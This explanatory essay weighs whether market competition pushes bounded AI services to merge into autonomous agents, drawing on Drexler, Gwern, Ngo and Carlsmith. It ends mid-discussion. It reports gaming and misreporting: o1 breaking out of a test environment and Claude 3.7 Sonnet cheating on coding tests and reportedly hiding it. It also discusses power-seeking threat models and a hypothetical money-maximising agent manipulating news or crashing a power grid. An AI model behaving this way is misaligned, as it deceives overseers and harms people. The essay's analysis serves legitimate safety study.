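# Does competition push bounded AI services to merge into autonomous agents?

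## Bounded services, autonomous agents and four ways of merging them

An AI system can do one defined job and stop, or it can combine many abilities and act on its own across many jobs. Researchers who study the long-term risks of AI disagree about which kind competition favours. Some expect markets to reward autonomous agents, because a system that doesn't have to wait for people gets more done. Others, above all the engineer Eric Drexler, expect collections of limited services to do the same work as cheaply and more reliably. The answer matters for arguments that AI systems may come to seek power over people, since those arguments usually rely on the premise that someone will have strong reasons to build autonomous agents.

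Imagine a company that uses four programs for business travel: one searches for flights, one checks fares against company policy, one makes the booking and one sorts the receipts. A travel manager looks at each result before the next program runs. If a storm cancels a flight, the manager starts again from the search. The company then replaces the programs with a single agent that has access to staff calendars, email and a credit card. The agent rebooks the cancelled flight at three in the morning, keeps a note that one engineer always misses the early train, and follows a standing instruction to get people where they need to be for as little money as possible.

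The company made four changes in moving from services to an agent. The tasks now share one model, the steps share one workflow and memory, nobody approves the results, and the system has a standing goal. The company could have made any one of these changes without the others.

### Tools, services and unified agents

The debate began with a simpler contrast between tools and agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) argued that advanced AI could remain a tool that gives information or advice and leaves every action to a person. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was reviewing a charity that expected a future AI to reshape the world in pursuit of a built-in goal. His counterexample was Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A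 driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

Karnofsky wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating from a data set D which action A would maximise some parameter P. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including A's likely effects and the other actions that scored well, while an agent executes A. On this account, a programmer who can separate the calculation from the step that follows can build either one, and Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software allowed this. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, acted as an agent when it gave its answers, but it could instead have displayed its top candidates with a score beside each.

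He had already heard the objection that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of rival teams. He replied that a programmer reckless enough to do that would be unlikely to stop and apply a theory of safe goals, so the danger called for security measures against reckless programmers. That is a fair point about what the charity should work on, but it leaves open whether teams would race to build agents. The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they would, because agents would beat tools at both acting and learning.

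Karnofsky and Gwern both distinguish tools from agents by whether they act. By that test, the flight search in the travel example is a tool and the booking program is not, since it spends the company's money. Yet the booking program is still very different from the agent that replaced it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, instead described services as systems that people typically optimise to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A bounded service, then, performs a defined task within limits and stops, and it may act on the world while it does so. Drexler's standard case is translation. A translation system might draw on a deep knowledge of chemistry or history, but it only translates the text it is given and then stops.

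Some bounded services are agents. Drexler expected people to want AI systems that plan and act, and he counted task-focused agents among the products that services would supply, so a successful AI agent does not refute him. He treated the unified agent as optional, meaning one system that combines many abilities and plans and acts across many tasks in pursuit of an objective. In its place he proposed comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, a model in which general intelligence belongs to a growing collection of services, including the service of developing new ones. When no existing service provides what a customer wants, other services help to design, test and maintain a new one.

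A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Within a few years the field had reorganised around foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt or prompt for many tasks. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), Drexler conceded that he had envisioned specialised systems behind specialised services, whereas a single general model could now translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He thought his picture of AI as services still held, because people still adapted the general model to particular roles.

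Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, put more weight on the omission. Barnett had understood Drexler to picture developers training a fresh model for each task in the economy, which made sense only while training was cheap. Foundation models also broadened the meaning of CAIS's central term, "general intelligence", which had referred to the whole collection of services. It now also described a single model's ability to apply what it had learned to almost any task.

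### Four changes that people call merging

In the comments under Barnett's essay, one reader argued that the services had largely merged. The reader said that all copies of ChatGPT were identical, with the same values and memories, and that if they ever tried to take over the world, they would act as something close to one agent. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was very general but still "just a bounded service", since its copies did not plot or coordinate with one another toward long-term goals.

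Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear which kind of merger each of them meant. The copies shared whatever the model had learned in training, but being copies did not give them a shared record of what each had done that morning, or a shared project. The reader was mostly worried about what would happen if developers connected such models, let them keep learning and set them to work as agents. That worry is reasonable, but it is about three further changes that do not follow from sharing a model.

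If the travel company's four programs shared only a model, an employee might not notice the change. All four would send their prompts to the same foundation model, perhaps because one contract costs less than four. No program would have access to what another did, the manager would still approve each step, and each run would still end when it returned a result.

Services can share a workflow and memory without sharing a model. The company keeps four models from four suppliers and connects them through an orchestrator, which divides a task, assigns the parts to other components and combines their results. All four write to one file for each trip, so the fare checker can use what the receipts program recorded last month. The manager still approves the purchase, and the orchestrator closes the file when the traveller gets home. Drexler's picture already included this much merging, since some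 of its services exist to coordinate others.

The company can also remove human approval from one narrow program and change nothing else, for example by letting the booking program buy any fare under £300 without asking. In high-frequency trading, one of Gwern's examples, an algorithm that only trades places its orders faster than a person could review them. Conversely, the single travel agent, with its full memory and its instruction that never expires, could submit every purchase to the manager and wait for approval. The company can also remove approval one step at a time. Karnofsky allowed that a tool might need to collect data, and that its programmers could drop particular steps of human review once they had seen the process work as intended.

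The remaining change, a standing goal, can occur without the other three. Suppose a small program looks for cheaper hotels every morning and sends the manager one suggestion. It has its own model, shares no memory with the flight programs and changes nothing without consent, but its work is never complete. A thermostat also has a very simple standing goal, and hardly anyone would call it a unified agent. Conversely, an agent might handle one trip from the first search to the last receipt, on one model, with one memory and without anyone's approval, then delete the file and stop. It would have undergone the other three changes and still fit the definition of a bounded service.

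All four changes come in degrees. A spending limit can be £300 or £30,000, and a goal can last for a trip, a financial year or as long as the company exists. The changes are also connected in practice. A model that can perform every step makes it easier to run the steps together, and a manager who has approved a thousand bookings without a correction may start to wonder why the approval step is there. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether one change tends to lead to the next, which needs its own evidence. If large general models become cheaper than small specialised ones, companies have a reason to share a model, but not yet a reason to stop checking what it does, let alone to give it an open-ended goal.

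### Where the economic claim enters the argument about power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) sets out the argument about power-seeking as a series of premises, one of which is about economics. He focuses on AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it has objectives, uses a model of the world to work out how to reach them, and then carries out the plan. Carlsmith's first example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A system has strategic awareness if its models of the world represent reasonably well the effects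 of gaining and keeping power over people. Such a system could work out, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the Go program, is a planner on this definition but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request counts as a planner only if it writes the plan to promote its own objectives.

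The argument then has six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith assigned each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
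| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, and in May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising the probability of the incentives premise from 80% to 100% would increase the 2021 product only to about 6.4%, while lowering it to 20% would reduce the product to about 1.3%. The economic question can therefore lower this risk estimate much more than it can raise it. The arithmetic is rough, since Carlsmith calls the numbers unstable and notes that a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true, for instance if someone built APS systems out of scientific curiosity.

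Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If people will pay for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table uses flammable wood, then in his sense there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. To defeat the premise, a critic would therefore have to show both that customers don't want a strategically aware planner and that developers can supply what customers do want at least as cheaply without building one. Carlsmith believes the premise mainly because such planning looks useful for a great many tasks. His remaining 20% doubt is mainly that it may not be, in which case collections of specialised systems, or models that do not plan in this sense, might be able to perform those tasks.

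The APS definition does not exactly match the division into tools, services and unified agents. Carlsmith allows that a system which can only answer questions may be an agentic planner. Many interacting parts may also form an agentic planner even if none of them is one alone, and a system may plan only after someone gives it a task, with no objectives between tasks. An APS system could therefore leave every action to a person, lack a single shared model and have no standing goal.

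The standing goal matters again when the question is whether such a system would seek power. In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith lists an adequate time horizon among the conditions for the kind of power-seeking he fears. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into other computers for extra processing power, even if that would help. He sees no strong argument that AIs with unbounded horizons are commercially useful, and he expects many valuable tasks to be short. But some are fairly long, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. Training might also produce a longer horizon than anyone intended, if it led a model to treat preventing harm in the distant future as part of being harmless.

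## The case that competition favours autonomous agents

The simplest reason to stop asking people to approve an AI's work is that they slow it down, and the delay matters more as the AI gets faster. Gwern bases this argument on Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a whole process runs when one part speeds up. If that part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process runs 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. However large s becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p), because the rest of the process still takes as long as before.

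Suppose an AI system spends 50 minutes drafting a contract and a manager spends 10 minutes approving it. Approval takes one sixth of the hour. Then a new model does the drafting ten times faster. The whole job now takes 15 minutes, so it is only four times as fast, and approval takes two thirds of the time. A third model that drafts ten times faster again would save less than five more minutes.

| AI's work | Human approval | Total | Approval's share | Speed-up from dropping approval |
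|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 17% | 1.2 times |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 67% | 3 times |
| 0.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 95% | 21 times |

With the first model, a rival that skips approval finishes in 50 minutes instead of 60. With the second, it finishes in 5 minutes instead of 15. At that point, dropping approval would save the company more time than switching to the third model. Each improvement in the AI makes the same ten minutes of approval a bigger competitive disadvantage, though whether to drop it also depends on how many mistakes the manager catches and what they would cost.

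Software companies have run into a similar problem. Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reads their results as support for his complaint that the industry now produces code faster than developers can read it. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, also describes review as the next bottleneck.

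In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*, the blogger apenwarr (2026) estimates that a simple bug fix takes 30 minutes to write and about five hours to get through review by a colleague. If an AI writes the fix in 3 minutes, the total falls by 8%, from 330 minutes to 303. The five hours come from a rule of thumb that each layer of approval makes a process ten times slower, and apenwarr knows of no theoretical basis for it. Almost all of that time is spent waiting, and the colleague may need only a few minutes to read the fix. This matters for Gwern's argument because a company in that position could recover most of the lost time by getting reviews done sooner, with a person still approving every change.

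The argument from speed is strongest where the delay itself loses money. It is weaker when an AI drafts contracts for a manager to approve, because the AI can draft the next contract while the manager reads the last. If a backlog builds up, the company can hire a second manager. Approval then adds to the wage bill but no longer limits how much the company produces.

### Trading and chess

High-frequency trading is such a business. Gwern points out that if a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however good its algorithm gets. A firm with many people in that position could not stay profitable. Gwern was therefore not surprised that the trading firm Knight Capital lost a fortune in 2012 before its staff could work out what had gone wrong.

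A faulty software update had left Knight's order router unable to track when orders had been filled. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2013), found that the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212, and that the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. Several of the failings the SEC listed were missing or inadequate automatic checks, such as one comparing the orders leaving the router with those coming in. The SEC did not fault Knight for letting the router trade without a person approving each order. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but nobody acted on them.

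Knight's losses fit Gwern's view that people can't approve each decision in a very fast market. They also suggest that automated limits, enforced at machine speed, might replace that approval. The router was a narrow program with one job, and taking people out of its decisions hadn't made it more general.

Gwern's other main case is about accuracy. In advanced chess, or freestyle chess, people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing, and the human partner chose among their suggestions. Around 2007, according to Gwern, players began to win mainly because their human opponents made mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square. After that, people contributed mostly by preparing openings. Gwern thinks something similar may have happened in aviation, where it is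 unclear whether a human pilot overseeing an autopilot still makes a flight safer.

The date of 2007 looks early. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 performances by teams at freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 with about as many by computers alone, using a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate the moves. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the stronger program's moves, but their average error per move was slightly higher than the computers'. So the teams were roughly level with the machines in those years, though the comparison can't isolate what the people added. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reports that a separate note by Gwern concluded that by the end of 2015 the best teams were mostly drawing against the best programs.

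People remained useful for even longer in correspondence chess, where players have far more time for each move. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards describes beating the reigning Russian correspondence champion in 2017 with a move he had found before the game and then confirmed by computer. A few years later, programs based on neural networks had made winning so hard that Edwards took the world title with a net score of two wins, one of them due to an opponent's clerical error. In some strong tournaments, every game is now drawn.

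People therefore stopped improving chess programs' play at different times, depending on how long they had to think. A person with about an hour for a whole game can easily do more harm than good. For about another decade, people with days for each move kept finding things the programs had missed. This fits the argument from speed quite well, but makes the chess record a poor guide to businesses where nobody is in a hurry. A chess program also has the whole position in front of it, while an AI system in a business may lack facts that nobody has written down, such as a manager's knowledge that a client is about to go bankrupt.

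Both cases rest on a claim about what customers want. Gwern argues that people would rather be driven to their destination than given directions. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a user would watch next. It replaced that system with one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for the results of its choices. The lead researcher called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said it worked because the new system accounted for how a recommendation affects what people watch later. Gwern allows that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

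### Acting in order to learn

Gwern's second argument would apply even if companies were happy to leave every final decision to people. He argues that an agent that can choose its own data, computation and experiments should get better at inference, and so should give better advice than a tool.

A system that chooses its own data can need far fewer examples. Suppose it has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, above which a component fails. If it receives test results at random temperatures, it needs about 100 of them to locate the threshold to within a degree. If it can choose the temperatures, it can test at 50 degrees, then at 25 or 75 depending on the result, halving the remaining range each time, and it needs only seven tests. In general, to reach an error of ε on a problem like this, a system needs on the order of 1/ε examples when they arrive at random and log(1/ε)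 when it can choose them.

A system that chooses its own computation can use more of it on hard questions. Designers can penalise a network slightly for each extra step, so that it learns to stop once it has a good answer. Choosing experiments matters most when success is rare. In a collection of random robot-arm movements, hardly any will grip an object, so a system that only trains on the collection has few successes to learn from. A robot that can try a movement, keep whatever came closest and vary it will learn to grip much sooner. AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning from records of human games, and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

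Language models benefit from this too. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions at the frontier of human knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered 56.8% correctly by reasoning alone and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code, according to a summary of Anthropic's results also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions, so the model couldn't look up the answers there.

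Gwern concedes that systems of this kind are harder to build and can need much more computation to train, but expects their advantage to grow with better hardware and harder problems. That seems right, but most of the actions in these examples are small. The system picks the next temperature, runs a search or thinks for a little longer, then answers and stops. A bounded service can do all of that. The argument works against systems that may only process the input they are given, but Drexler was defending a broader class of systems.

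### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Every policy open to a tool is also open to an agent, because an agent can always choose to report its answer and do nothing else. The agent's best policy must therefore perform at least as well as the tool's, and it can perform better where actions help.

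Gwern attaches two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when it should not act. Where acting is useful, it also needs a long enough horizon to make exploration worthwhile, because exploration uses resources now and brings benefits only later. An agent that handles a single booking may never gain enough from its experiments to justify them.

Even when both conditions are met, the proof doesn't show what a company should buy, because V measures only performance. If an agent saves £3 more per booking than a tool but costs £4 more to run, the company should keep the tool. The proof also leaves out reliability. It compares the best policy in each set, but a customer gets whatever policy the training produced. An agent that could have learned to leave non-refundable tickets alone may not have learned it. V also leaves out liability. When an agent buys the wrong ticket without asking,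 its owner or its supplier may have to pay, and either might reasonably prefer a product that can't buy anything.

The proof also compares agents with tools, so it doesn't directly cover the many bounded services that already act. It can be extended to them, because a unified agent could choose to do one task and stop, and so could match any bounded service. But the extended version has the same gaps, and they may be larger, because a system with more possible actions has more ways to go wrong.

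Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* argued for a similar conclusion by considering what a tool would advise. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and could be very effective if it could act. For almost any goal, then, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not create an agent that carries on. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop restricts the tool but not the plan. That is correct, but a user who wants one contract drafted has little reason to accept an agent that never finishes, and can turn the plan down unless the tool misleads them, which Armstrong thought possible.

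### Why it may not pay to divide the work

Gwern's arguments are mainly about whether a system should act. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to a different part of Drexler's picture, the division of work among services. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, Ngo agreed that services would probably be able to replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he worried that making each service more powerful would make it harder to ensure that it is safe on its own, while making it less powerful would make it harder to combine with others into something that can compete with a unified agent.

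One of his reasons is that many complex tasks don't divide cleanly. His example was writing the post itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on wide background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the post, or what the first would pass to the second.

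Ngo accepted that an advanced AI might have parts, but he expected them to work better if training determined what each one did and how they communicated, because people know too little about how best to organise thought to design this themselves. Even in 2019, systems trained as a whole were outperforming systems assembled from separately designed pieces. Drexler's model requires each service to have a known task. Ngo pointed out that without this requirement, each lobe of the human brain could be called a service, and the collection would be as dangerous as any other agent.

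Language models have made this contrast less sharp, because developers no longer have to choose between writing out every interface by hand and accepting one that nobody can read. An orchestrator can send another model instructions in ordinary English, which a person can read even though no engineer specified the format. These messages may still leave out much of what the first model took into account, so Ngo's problem with the essay remains.

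Ngo also argued that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many services need similar faculties, it should be cheaper to build them once and share them. He added that people pick up new tasks quickly, and that a system with the same ability would not need retraining for each one. In a passage that Gwern quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier argued that by the time anyone had written special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, some of the tasks would have changed and new ones would have appeared.

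Foundation models have largely confirmed this part of the argument, since a user can often give one a new task with a paragraph of instructions. Ngo also thought that a system with these abilities would be the kind of general AI that people usually worry about, and no longer a service. That doesn't follow, because a model can learn a task from a paragraph, perform it once and stop. Its ability to do many tasks gives nobody a reason to let it keep going.

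### Carlsmith's three sources of incentive

Gwern and Ngo argue that one design will outperform another. Carlsmith asks the broader question of why anyone would build APS systems, the strategically aware planners in his argument about power-seeking. He begins with reasons why an automated economy might do without them. Tasks such as translating text or classifying proteins don't seem to need a planner. Specialisation has benefits, as it does for factory workers, and highly specialised systems may need less planning and less awareness of the wider world. Developers might also avoid APS systems because of the danger, or because the systems might deserve moral concern. He expects a wide variety of other systems to exist alongside any APS systems, and thinks APS systems might not matter much.

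Carlsmith still finds the incentives strong, mainly because planning is a very general way to get a particular result, especially in complicated, unfamiliar settings with little room for trial and error. Running a business, a laboratory or a political campaign fits this description, as do many of the smaller jobs within each, such as dealing with people or dividing a budget. Strategic awareness helps because a planner has to understand its situation and its options for reaching its goal. Carlsmith thinks planning could also help a system that only makes predictions, since it would have to decide which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

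Most of Carlsmith's explicit doubts are about this first source. People plan in order to do these things, but training shapes AI systems differently from how evolution shaped people. His impression is that claims of the form "humans use Y to do X, so an AI will need Y too" have a poor track record. In 2021 he could not tell whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the video game *StarCraft* were using high-level planning, though one might have expected those tasks to require it. Self-driving cars managed with little understanding of what was going on around them.

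AI companies have since moved towards systems that plan and act over longer periods. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's lead over its other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites measurements by METR, which evaluates AI systems, in which the length of the tasks that AIs can complete has grown exponentially. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that longer tasks require more initiative. This is good evidence that planning is useful, and it weakens Carlsmith's doubt about code in particular. It is weaker evidence about strategic awareness, because a program can do a week-long engineering task, which has a definite end, without considering what would happen if it gained power over anyone.

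The second source is the techniques available to developers. Even if a task doesn't require a planner, the cheapest way to automate it might produce one. Many useful tasks come with little training data, so developers may want a system that can learn new tasks from very few examples. The best way to build one might be to train planners with a broad understanding of the world, then fine-tune them for particular jobs. Training on large amounts of internet text also makes it hard to keep a model from learning about its strategic situation. Carlsmith presents all this as an imaginable scenario, not a forecast. Part of it has happened, since developers do train broad models first and adapt them afterwards. But they didn't have to start by training planners, because a model gains much of that broad understanding by learning to predict text.

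Finally, planning and awareness could appear as byproducts of sophistication. A sufficiently capable system trained only to predict text might begin to make and carry out plans internally, and its developers might not be able to tell. It might also infer strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless. Carlsmith says only that such things could happen in principle. He thinks they are more likely if planning is useful, because heavy optimisation tends to produce useful kinds of thinking whether or not anyone wants them. The third source therefore partly depends on the first, and both would weaken if planning turned out to be less useful than it looks. Carlsmith says he would be substantially comforted if APS systems were not uniquely useful for any task people want done.

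Yudkowsky and Soares argue, much less tentatively, that AIs become more driven as a byproduct of training them to be more effective, and that developers can't get docile tools just by wanting them. Their examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating. Neither company asked for this behaviour, but both models were trying to finish a task that someone had set them. These cases support the claim that planning can emerge without developers asking for it, but they don't show that a model will keep pursuing a goal after its task is over.

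### Which of the four changes the arguments support

Most of the economic pressure in these arguments is to remove human approval. Amdahl's law, the trading case and the chess case all give reasons to do so, and Ngo expects efficiency eventually to push out even chief executives who can't improve on an AI's advice. None of this requires a general system, and Knight's router and the chess programs were highly specialised. Gwern's argument about learning, like the superset proof, supports letting a system take actions, but a service can do that within a single task, and its owner can still require human approval for the important ones.

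Ngo argues that some tasks don't divide and that interfaces work better when training shapes them. Both points favour a shared workflow and memory. So does Carlsmith's point that planning is useful, since a planner needs to know what has already happened and what comes next. The case for a shared model rests instead on the faculties that tasks have in common, the ability to learn new tasks without retraining, and Carlsmith's argument about available techniques. A company could accept all these arguments and still have a person check every result.

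These arguments give very little reason to think that competition favours systems with a standing goal. YouTube's recommender is the best commercial example, because the company wants people to keep watching next month as well as tonight, but it only recommends videos. Carlsmith's byproducts might include a lasting goal, but it would be an accident of training, not something customers had asked for. Ngo comes closest to a general argument. He expects that agents which optimise without limit, once built, will eventually overtake collections of services, because they will have a more efficient internal structure and will put more effort into improving themselves. He also doubts that international coordination could stop people from building them. Even if he is right about both, a company that wants contracts drafted would still need a reason to build the first such agent.

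## The case that bounded services stay competitive

Drexler's main economic claim is that nobody has a good commercial reason to build that first agent. His 2019 report answered two common arguments that general agents will arrive anyway: that AI systems able to improve themselves will almost unavoidably become general agents, and that such agents will be too valuable to resist. He replied that people value an AI system for what it can do, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or disarming an opponent. Buyers therefore compare the quality and reliability of the results, and the time, money and effort needed to get them. Drexler expected curiosity and old ambitions to draw some researchers towards self-directed, human-like agents, but he thought the stronger pressures of military and economic competition did not in themselves call for such agents.

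This seems right for a company that wants contracts drafted. It is less convincing for an owner who wants money and doesn't mind which service earns it, because that owner wants an open-ended goal pursued. Drexler describes such a case as a danger. A system with internet access aims to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts, and it could make a bet against a company pay off by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. The owner could instead buy services that propose ventures, choose one and buy more services to run it, so the exception matters only if handing over the whole job earns more. Drexler calls money-maximising agents a particularly difficult problem, but he doesn't work out how strong the temptation to build them would be.

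### New abilities on demand

Drexler argues that a changing economy needs a general way to add new abilities, which development services provide in his model, and that no single service needs every ability. He is replying to the concern that even a buyer who only wants results might prefer one system with every ability, because nobody knows what next year's tasks will be.

He pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile covering the tasks it can perform. A translation service covers a small area and a general assistant covers a large one. When a request falls into a gap between tiles, a development service builds a new service to cover it. The first customer waits longer and pays more, because someone has to gather data and train a system, but later customers can use the result straight away. Many small tiles can cover as much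 of the space as one large tile, so developers have less reason to make any single system as broad as possible.

The plan requires highly capable development services. Drexler's reason to expect them is that if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate the human tasks that remain in AI research. By 2019, programs were already searching for better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define what to search. AI progress could therefore speed up without any system rewriting itself.

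The same reasoning also applies against the argument from self-improvement. A system that could turn itself into a powerful general agent would first have to be good at developing AI, and its owners could use that ability to improve ordinary products. Drexler saw no compelling reason for them to seal AI development inside one opaque system, where they could no longer inspect, test and recombine the parts.

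Foundation models can now do many of the tasks that fall between existing services without any new training. Developers still have to decide what a new service should do, test it and monitor its performance, but the system that does the work often already exists.

Drexler also answered Gwern's argument that agents learn more because they act. Many copies of a system can act while a central developer does the learning. If N self-driving cars pool their records, the developer gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time, and each car bears 1/N of the training cost. One car driven for two hours a day would take almost 1,400 years to record a million hours of driving, while 100,000 such cars would take five days. The developer can then test the improved software before sending it out, and each car runs a fixed version until the next update. The fleet still has to act for the developer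 to learn, but no individual car needs to take risks to learn something for later trips.

By 2023, Drexler could add that language models had gained much knowledge and skill with little or no learning from action. But a system's behaviour can change even if its model is fixed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report, pointed out that a system can learn or plan while in use, for instance by keeping notes in an external memory. The travel agent that remembers which engineer misses the early train already does this on a small scale.

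### What optimisation removes

Drexler argues that stronger optimisation for a bounded task makes a system's abilities narrower and its plans less strange. People who worry about advanced AI often expect the opposite. Engineers who improve a machine for one purpose remove whatever doesn't serve that purpose, which is why a racing car can't carry a load of passengers.

In a simple version of the argument, developers train a service to maximise V − λC, where V is the value of its result, C is the computation it uses and λ is the weight they give to saving computation. Thinking about chemistry may raise V when the service is translating a chemistry paper. Thinking about how to gain influence over the customer raises C without raising V, so training tends to remove it, and stronger optimisation removes more of it. Drexler writes that well-optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream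 about world domination". For this to hold, he says, the task must have limits in space, time and scope, and training must penalise resource use and unwanted side effects. Developers can set λ higher than the real price of computing if they want a narrower system.

Drexler also predicted that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. That was wrong for the models most people now use, since the same model can translate a letter, plan a route and help prove a theorem. Its developer spreads the cost of these abilities over millions of users, and training on one kind of text often improves performance on another. Extra abilities can therefore add little cost per user, or even improve the model enough to justify their cost, whereas Drexler expected developers to leave them out to save money.

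The argument holds up better for what a model does during a single task. There is little reason for a model to spend computation on route planning while translating a letter, and a company that pays for each word of output has good reason to prevent unrelated work. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than what Drexler offered, because the model can still plan routes when given a different prompt.

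There is also a problem with V. Training removes computation that doesn't raise the score, which can differ from computation the customer doesn't want. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, getting around the tests took little computation and earned a good score. More pressure to save computation could have made such shortcuts more likely. Drexler's argument is a reason to think a well-bounded service is unlikely to make long-range plans for power, but it is a much weaker reason to think the service won't cheat within its task.

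### Why specialists might win

People divide work among specialists. A chemical company, for example, employs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. Each learns a body of knowledge that has little to do with the others', so all of them can learn at once. Drexler argues that merging their daily work would bring little benefit even if one worker could learn everything, as an AI could, because the accountant's figures hardly ever affect the chemist's next step. Someone has to coordinate them, but that is a separate job that requires only a little of what each of them knows.

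He also expected specialists to perform better outside familiar situations. A system that learns to drive only from roads will rarely see a child chase a ball into traffic. Children often chase balls in playgrounds, so a component trained to predict human behaviour in many settings could warn the driving system of the danger. The driving system gets this broad knowledge from a component that other products can also use.

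This example now partly supports the other side. A foundation model trained on a wide range of text and video has also learned about children and playgrounds, and the same system can use that knowledge when it interprets the road. Drexler doubted that training one system on radically different tasks would bring a compelling advantage, because skills transferred poorly even between similar video games. Transfer turned out to be much better once developers trained systems on huge amounts of text.

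His most striking evidence is a translation program from 2017, in which a managing component sent each sentence fragment to a few small networks chosen from thousands. The networks started out alike and specialised in different aspects of language during training. This design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. It shows that even a task that looks indivisible can benefit from a division of labour. But the developers trained the specialists together as parts of one product, and a customer couldn't buy one separately. That fits Ngo's view that an AI's parts work best when training determines what each one does.

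Drexler replied that an integrated agent still has to reproduce the structure of a complicated task. In an email that Shah published, Drexler disputed that integration brings any gain, and called the supposed efficiency of integrated agents an "illusion of simplicity" that comes from hiding the mechanism. Shah was not persuaded and, like Ngo, pointed to the success of systems trained as a whole. Shah expected services to come first, because they need less computation, and integrated systems to replace them gradually, task by task, as computation, data and model size grew.

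### Parts that can check one another

Even if an integrated system performs slightly better on average, a buyer may prefer separate parts because they are easier to trust. According to Drexler, engineers can test a component on its own, reuse one that has worked well elsewhere, ask several systems for competing proposals, and set one system to find faults in another's work. The travel company could run last year's bookings through a new fare checker, compare its decisions with the old one's, and switch suppliers without changing anything else. If a single agent both checked fares and booked flights, the company would find it harder to replace only the fare checking.

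The value of a second opinion depends on whether the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 bookings break company policy and each of two fare checkers misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, about 10 bad bookings get past both. If they miss the same ones, 100 do, and the second checker adds expense without catching any more violations.

Drexler considered the ability of services to check one another independently an advantage over general agents. Others had argued that several superintelligent agents with the same knowledge and objectives would reason so similarly that none could act as an independent check on the rest. But two services that run on the same foundation model may also share blind spots, even when they have different instructions. In 2023, Drexler answered that developers can make models differ through training, fine-tuning and prompts, and can choose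 whether to let them communicate or keep memories. That should reduce the overlap, but a company would have to measure how much remains, because it can't tell from the design alone.

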